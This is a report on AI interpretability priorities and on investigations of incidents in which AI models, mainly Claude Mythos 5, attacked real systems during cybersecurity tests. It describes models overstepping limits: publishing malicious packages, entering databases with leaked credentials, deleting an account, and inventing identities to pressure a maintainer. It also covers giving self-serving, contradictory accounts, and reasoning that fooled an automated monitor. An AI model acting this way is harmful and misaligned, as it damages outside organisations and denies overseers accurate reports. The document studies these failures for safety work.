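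Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misalignment that models do not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise. Lindsey attributes the change partly to the decline of written reasoning and the growing need to investigate real incidents, including cybersecurity incidents involving Claude.

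Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, in December 2025, when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering of models. The team now chooses problems that matter directly for AI safety and suit its skills, and it judges progress by empirical results. This does not mean the team expects activations to be useful for every problem. Its criticism of existing techniques, quoted at the start, came from the same period.

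The two teams' priorities are now fairly similar, but developers differ in what they publish about particular models. Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 include detailed results from reading activations. The OpenAI findings on GPT-6 Astra that Lindsey cites concern written reasoning, though OpenAI has also brought in Goodfire to study its models' internals. Google DeepMind's announcement describes a research strategy, not an audit of a particular model.

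Much of the detailed public evidence on white-box audits before release comes from Anthropic, which developed NLAs, audits its own models with them and chooses which cases to publish. The three Opus 4.6 investigations all produced a plausible explanation. Outsiders cannot work out how often NLAs help without a count of the investigations in which their output was misleading or unhelpful.

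## Investigations of real incidents

An audit before release looks for behaviour that may never occur, whereas investigators of an incident already know what the model did and have to work out what it believed and why it continued. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The investigators used NLAs and several black-box methods on the same transcripts, so the two approaches can be compared unusually directly.

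### What the models did

In each test, the model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's machines. The prompt said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models. Seven runs produced the four incidents:

| Model | What it did | What its written reasoning said about the target |
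|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Simulated |
| An internal research model | Lost its assigned target, broke into an unrelated company's system while looking for another, and later stopped | Simulated, until it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
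| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried eight times to give up an impossible task, but the command did not work, and then entered an outside system | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic had described the first three incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). That account largely accepted what the models had written. It said that the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September Anthropic withdrew this reading and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

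Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcripts. Its first search, of about 141,000 runs, missed a set that included the Opus 4.6 incident. A later search covered roughly 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the software flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Using an NLA for a search of this size would have taken far too much compute.

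### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

Anthropic's main method was to read each model's actions alongside its chain of thought. Mythos 5 wrote that a website's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and not acceptable, then decided that the internet was probably simulated. It never systematically tested whether that was true. When outside security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

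To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the evidence, the investigators showed other copies of the model each tool result in isolation. These copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model identified the results as signs of the real internet only 1% of the time in its reasoning. It described them as part of the simulation 72% of the time and did not address the question in the remaining cases. For the internal research model, while it was debating whether the internet was real, the shares identified as real were 66% for separate copies and 31% for the original run.

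The gap for Mythos 5 is large, but bias may not explain all of it. The separate copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. They also saw the results without the earlier context, which falsely stated that there was no internet access. A model that relied on its instructions had some reason to expect a simulation.

The investigators also cut the transcripts off at many points, inserted a question from a human and sampled the model's answers. Just after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in up to about 88% of answers. The rate fell to about 15% over the next couple of hundred actions and was close to zero by the time the model published the package. It rose again to about 40% after the software condensed the long transcript a second time to save space. The model's answer therefore depended heavily on how much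 of its earlier work was in its context.

Some of Mythos 5's answers also contradicted one another. When it conceded a small chance of real harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the concession and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic considers this effect small, but it is a reason to doubt that Mythos 5 was simply reporting what it believed.

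Opus 4.7, by contrast, said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had authorisation. When the investigators asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. The model could therefore work out the right answer, though the question strongly hinted at it.

Anthropic's main reservation, besides the familiar limit of incomplete chains of thought, is that the wording of a follow-up question changes the answers. For example, "What's going on?" often gets a different response from a direct question about the real internet.

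### Changing the evidence and running the model again

If a model continued because it believed the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. The investigators tested this by resampling. They edited a transcript, much as a black-box tester edits a prompt, and had the model continue from that point many times. For longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the tool results.

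| Model | Edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet is real | It said the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but still acted outside the test about 45% of the time |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host is live on the public internet | It never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so |
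| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company is years old | It engaged with the real site in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access is not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target is real | It backed off in 100% of runs, compared with 5.5% before |

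These results are more informative about why the models continued than their written reasoning is. Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so further proof of that made no difference, but evidence about permission did. Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain. Ordinary evidence changed what it wrote but had little effect on its actions, so its stated belief did not determine them. Yet an unambiguous statement did stop it from following its original plan. Perhaps the model needed only enough doubt to keep calling the target simulated.

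Resampling also overturned one of the more hopeful conclusions from July. The internal research model had stopped by itself when it recognised a real company, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. When the investigators reran the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might still have stopped later, but the original outcome was probably lucky. Reading the transcript or its activations could not have revealed this, because both record only the original run.

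When the same model had a working command for ending an impossible task and a promise of no penalty, it always quit within four turns of losing its original target. Mythos 5 also responded to reminders of the task's scope, but the effect faded quickly. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, and 40% of the time when three of its own turns had followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects that this momentum also contributed to the biased reasoning.

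The edited transcripts could not perfectly reproduce the original tests. They also kept the model's earlier actions, so some of the misbehaviour may have come from the model continuing the pattern of those actions.

### What the NLAs added

The investigators checked whether Mythos 5's activations showed doubt about what it wrote. They looked at 234 actions in which it explicitly called the environment simulated. In 44 of these (19%), NLA explanations indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not raise the possibility. For instance, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, but the explanation described a real one.

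A second tool, the template lens (T-lens), measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, words such as "perhaps" and "probably" stood out at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Anthropic treats agreement between the two tools as meaningful evidence that the activations encoded a concept, but notes that NLAs confabulate and that single-word scores are hard to interpret.

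Another possible explanation for the NLA result is that the activation verbalizer, normally a retrained copy of the model, recognised a Stripe page from the activation and added the word "real" itself. The separate copies of Mythos 5 similarly classified most tool results as real. A comparable NLA figure from a simulated test would help to settle this, but the assessment gives a control only for the T-lens.

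NLA explanations of Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions sometimes described the model as making excuses. They did so consistently for 103 (4%) of the 2,430 answers in which it called its actions harmless. One explanation described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the NLA may only have described the text.

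For the internal research model, the investigators had a comparison. In 210 answers it said it would not act against a real target but continued anyway, and 10 of these answers gave the signal. None of the answers in which it accepted that the target was real and stopped did so. This looks like support for the NLA, but there may have been very few answers of the second kind. If they were the remaining 15 answers to the same question, the chance of seeing no signal would be

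$$\left(1-\frac{10}{210}\right)^{15} \approx 48\%$$

even if the signal were equally common in both groups.

Anthropic calls the evidence from activations inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggestive. The findings of biased reasoning and recklessness don't depend on it, because the other methods established them. The NLAs were relevant to a narrower question, whether Mythos 5 knew that its stated reasons were bad. The investigators found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of this.

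### Which results Anthropic trusts most

Anthropic writes that "we trust CoT and follow-up answers the most", because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about resampling and interpretability, since their results depend on details of the set-up and leave more room for interpretation. Resampling needs no activations, so this does not rank black-box methods above white-box ones. Anthropic also says that resampling and interpretability have the advantage of not relying on the model's account of itself, which matters when a model may not know that it is biased.

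The ranking is somewhat surprising because trusting the chain of thought led Anthropic to the wrong conclusion in July. A familiar method is easier to use, but the model's account can still be false. In these incidents, the most informative results came from comparing what the models said with what they did under changed conditions.

Anthropic's advice about numbers favours resampling. Language models graded most of the outputs, and people could not check them all, so the investigators have the most confidence in differences between conditions marked by the same grader. Suppose a grader detects 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If the true rate is $p$, it will report

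$$0.8p + 0.1(1-p)$$

True rates of 20% and 60% would appear as 24% and 52%. Both figures are wrong, but the second condition is still clearly worse. The comparison holds only if the grader makes the same errors in both conditions. An edit that fills a transcript with the word "real" could affect the grader as well as the model.

Mythos 5's reasoning misled an automated monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its offline monitors on the incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, apparently because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The same monitor would have caught the internal research model only because that model eventually wrote about the harm it had done, so removing the reasoning from every transcript would not be safe either.

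### The AI Security Institute's incident

AISI's security staff discovered a separate incident on 28 July, when they noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity task, in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

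AISI was more careful than Anthropic had been five days earlier about what the agent believed, saying that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) described AISI's attempt to find out by running simulated versions of the test and questioning the model. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar but less prominent results.

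These conclusions closely match those Anthropic reached about the earlier incident, and AISI's methods did not require reading activations. AISI (2026) says Anthropic analysed AISI's incident independently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. According to Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, Anthropic judged the behaviour to be severe overreach and dishonesty.

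The two organisations apparently disagree over whether newer models did better because of better training or awareness of being evaluated (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Simulated replications are poorly suited to resolving this disagreement. In Anthropic's replication of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But whenever a model justified its actions by saying that the environment was fake, that claim was true. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. That seems sensible, since the models in the real incidents gave the same justification when it was false.

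### What an outsider could have found

A careful reader of the Mythos 5 transcript, which Anthropic published, could see that the model noticed signs of the real internet and explained them away, and that some of its actions, such as looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, had little to do with an exercise. A reader of the Opus 4.7 transcripts, which Anthropic has not released, could see that the model recognised a real company and hardly considered whether it had permission. That is enough to accuse the models of biased or reckless reasoning. But a reader could not tell from transcripts which evidence would have stopped the models, or that the internal research model stopped largely by luck. To find that out, an outsider would have to run the models from the middle of a transcript with the same safeguards off, which requires the developer's cooperation but not the weights.

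The search for a cause in training depended on records that only Anthropic has. Anthropic found Mythos 5 excusing reckless or dishonest acts as simulated in about 0.025% of its reinforcement-learning episodes. The behaviour became rarer during training, so training did not obviously reward it, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. But it found that it had left out some training tasks designed to teach the model to respect limits, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. A version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

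That admission and the reversal of July's conclusion count in the assessment's favour. But Anthropic was investigating its own models. It designed the graders, chose the questions and decided which transcript to publish, and no outsider had checked its conclusions when it published them. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. In July, Anthropic also planned to let METR sample from the models involved. With that access, METR could repeat the questioning and the resampling, but it would also need the activations to check the NLAs' output.
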